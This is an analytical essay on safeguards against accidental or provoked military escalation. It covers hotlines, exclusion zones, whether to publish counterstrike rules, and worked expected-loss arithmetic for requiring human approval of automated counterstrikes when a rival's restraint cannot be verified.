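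A hotline call has to reach someone in time to be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In February 2023, however, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. When Syria shot down a Russian Il-20 in 2018, Russia said Israel had warned it over their military hotline less than a minute before an Israeli raid, which Israel disputed. A minute is too little time to move a large aircraft out of danger. Hotlines are mainly useful for preventing counterstrikes, and only if officers answer them at night and have permission to talk.

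A government can declare an exclusion zone without talking to its rivals. It announces an area in which it may fire on intruders, so that innocent ships and aircraft can stay out. During the Falklands War in 1982, Britain declared a zone 200 nautical miles in radius around the islands. A British submarine then sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people. Britain had warned that it might also attack threatening ships elsewhere, but many people had assumed that ships outside the zone were safe. A government that declares a zone for automatic weapons should also state clearly what the weapons may do outside it.

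An agreement between two rivals does not bind a third party that wants them to fight, but it can make it harder for that party to provoke a fight. For example, officers who already meet every year may find it easier to compare radar records after a strange incident.

### Whether to publish a safeguard

A secret safeguard cannot reassure a rival or deter a provocateur, who may stage an attack wrongly believing that it will trigger an automatic counterstrike. Publishing the safeguard could prevent the attempt, but it might also show a real attacker where the defence is slow.

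Suppose publication would cut the yearly chance that a staged attack triggers a wrongful response from 4 to 1 per cent, and raise the chance of a successful real attack from 5 to 6 per cent. If *F* is the loss from a wrongful response and *M* is the loss from a successful attack, publication is worthwhile when 0.03*F* is greater than 0.01*M*, which means *F* is more than a third of *M*. Counterstrikes easily meet that condition when the wrongful response could be a war. A ship's gun probably does not, because *M* is far larger than *F*.

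It therefore makes sense for governments to publish their rules for counterstrikes and keep most interception settings secret. A government could announce that two officers in different headquarters must approve every counterstrike, and that its weapons keep sealed records. An attacker would learn little from this, except that a counterstrike may take a few minutes longer. Knowing the camera locations, classification thresholds and exact length of a hold-fire window would help an attacker much more.

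Keeping a setting secret only works for a while, however. Crews tell people about it, enemies capture equipment, and anyone can measure a delay by sending a drone and timing the response. A safeguard that would fail as soon as an opponent learned about it needs replacing whether or not the government publishes it.

A government's announcement that it has not automated its counterstrikes is also weak evidence on its own, since a government that had secretly automated them would say the same. Rivals would have more reason to believe a government that invited their officers to an exercise and let them watch as it cut the link to one of its rocket batteries and nothing fired. But the officers would learn only how that battery behaved that day.

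### Restraint that nobody can verify

Governments have reason to adopt some safeguards whatever their rivals do, though many will ask why they should restrain their own weapons if they cannot check a rival's.

Suppose a country considers requiring human approval for counterstrikes. Without this rule, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a provocation will set off an unnecessary war, with a loss of 1,000 units. Requiring approval would prevent that expected loss of 20 units a year. There is also a 5 per cent chance of a real attack, in which the slower reply would add 100 units of loss, an expected loss of 5. Requiring approval is clearly better, even if the rival automates everything.

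The result changes if the country could lose most of its launchers by replying slowly. If that loss is 600 units, the expected loss from waiting is 30, and restraint by one side alone is no longer worthwhile. Suppose that if the rival also held back, the chance of a real attack would fall from 5 to 3 per cent, perhaps because each side would be less afraid of the other's automatic weapons. The expected loss from waiting would then fall to 18, and requiring approval would again be the better choice. If *s* is the probability that the rival is really holding back, the expected loss is 30 − 12*s*, which is below 20 only when *s* is greater than 83 per cent.

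Verification matters in this second situation, and 83 per cent is a high level of confidence to have in a rival's software. Sealed records would show only that the rival had followed the rule up to that point, so a physical limit, such as a short range, would be easier to trust.

Rivals may be able to make some promises without inspection when each side has its own reasons to keep them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's systems, but neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war.

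A country in the second situation can also try to return to the first by hiding or dispersing its launchers. If this reduces the loss from a slow reply from 600 units to 300, the expected loss from waiting falls to 15. Requiring human approval is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and concrete shelters may be easier to obtain than an inspection treaty.
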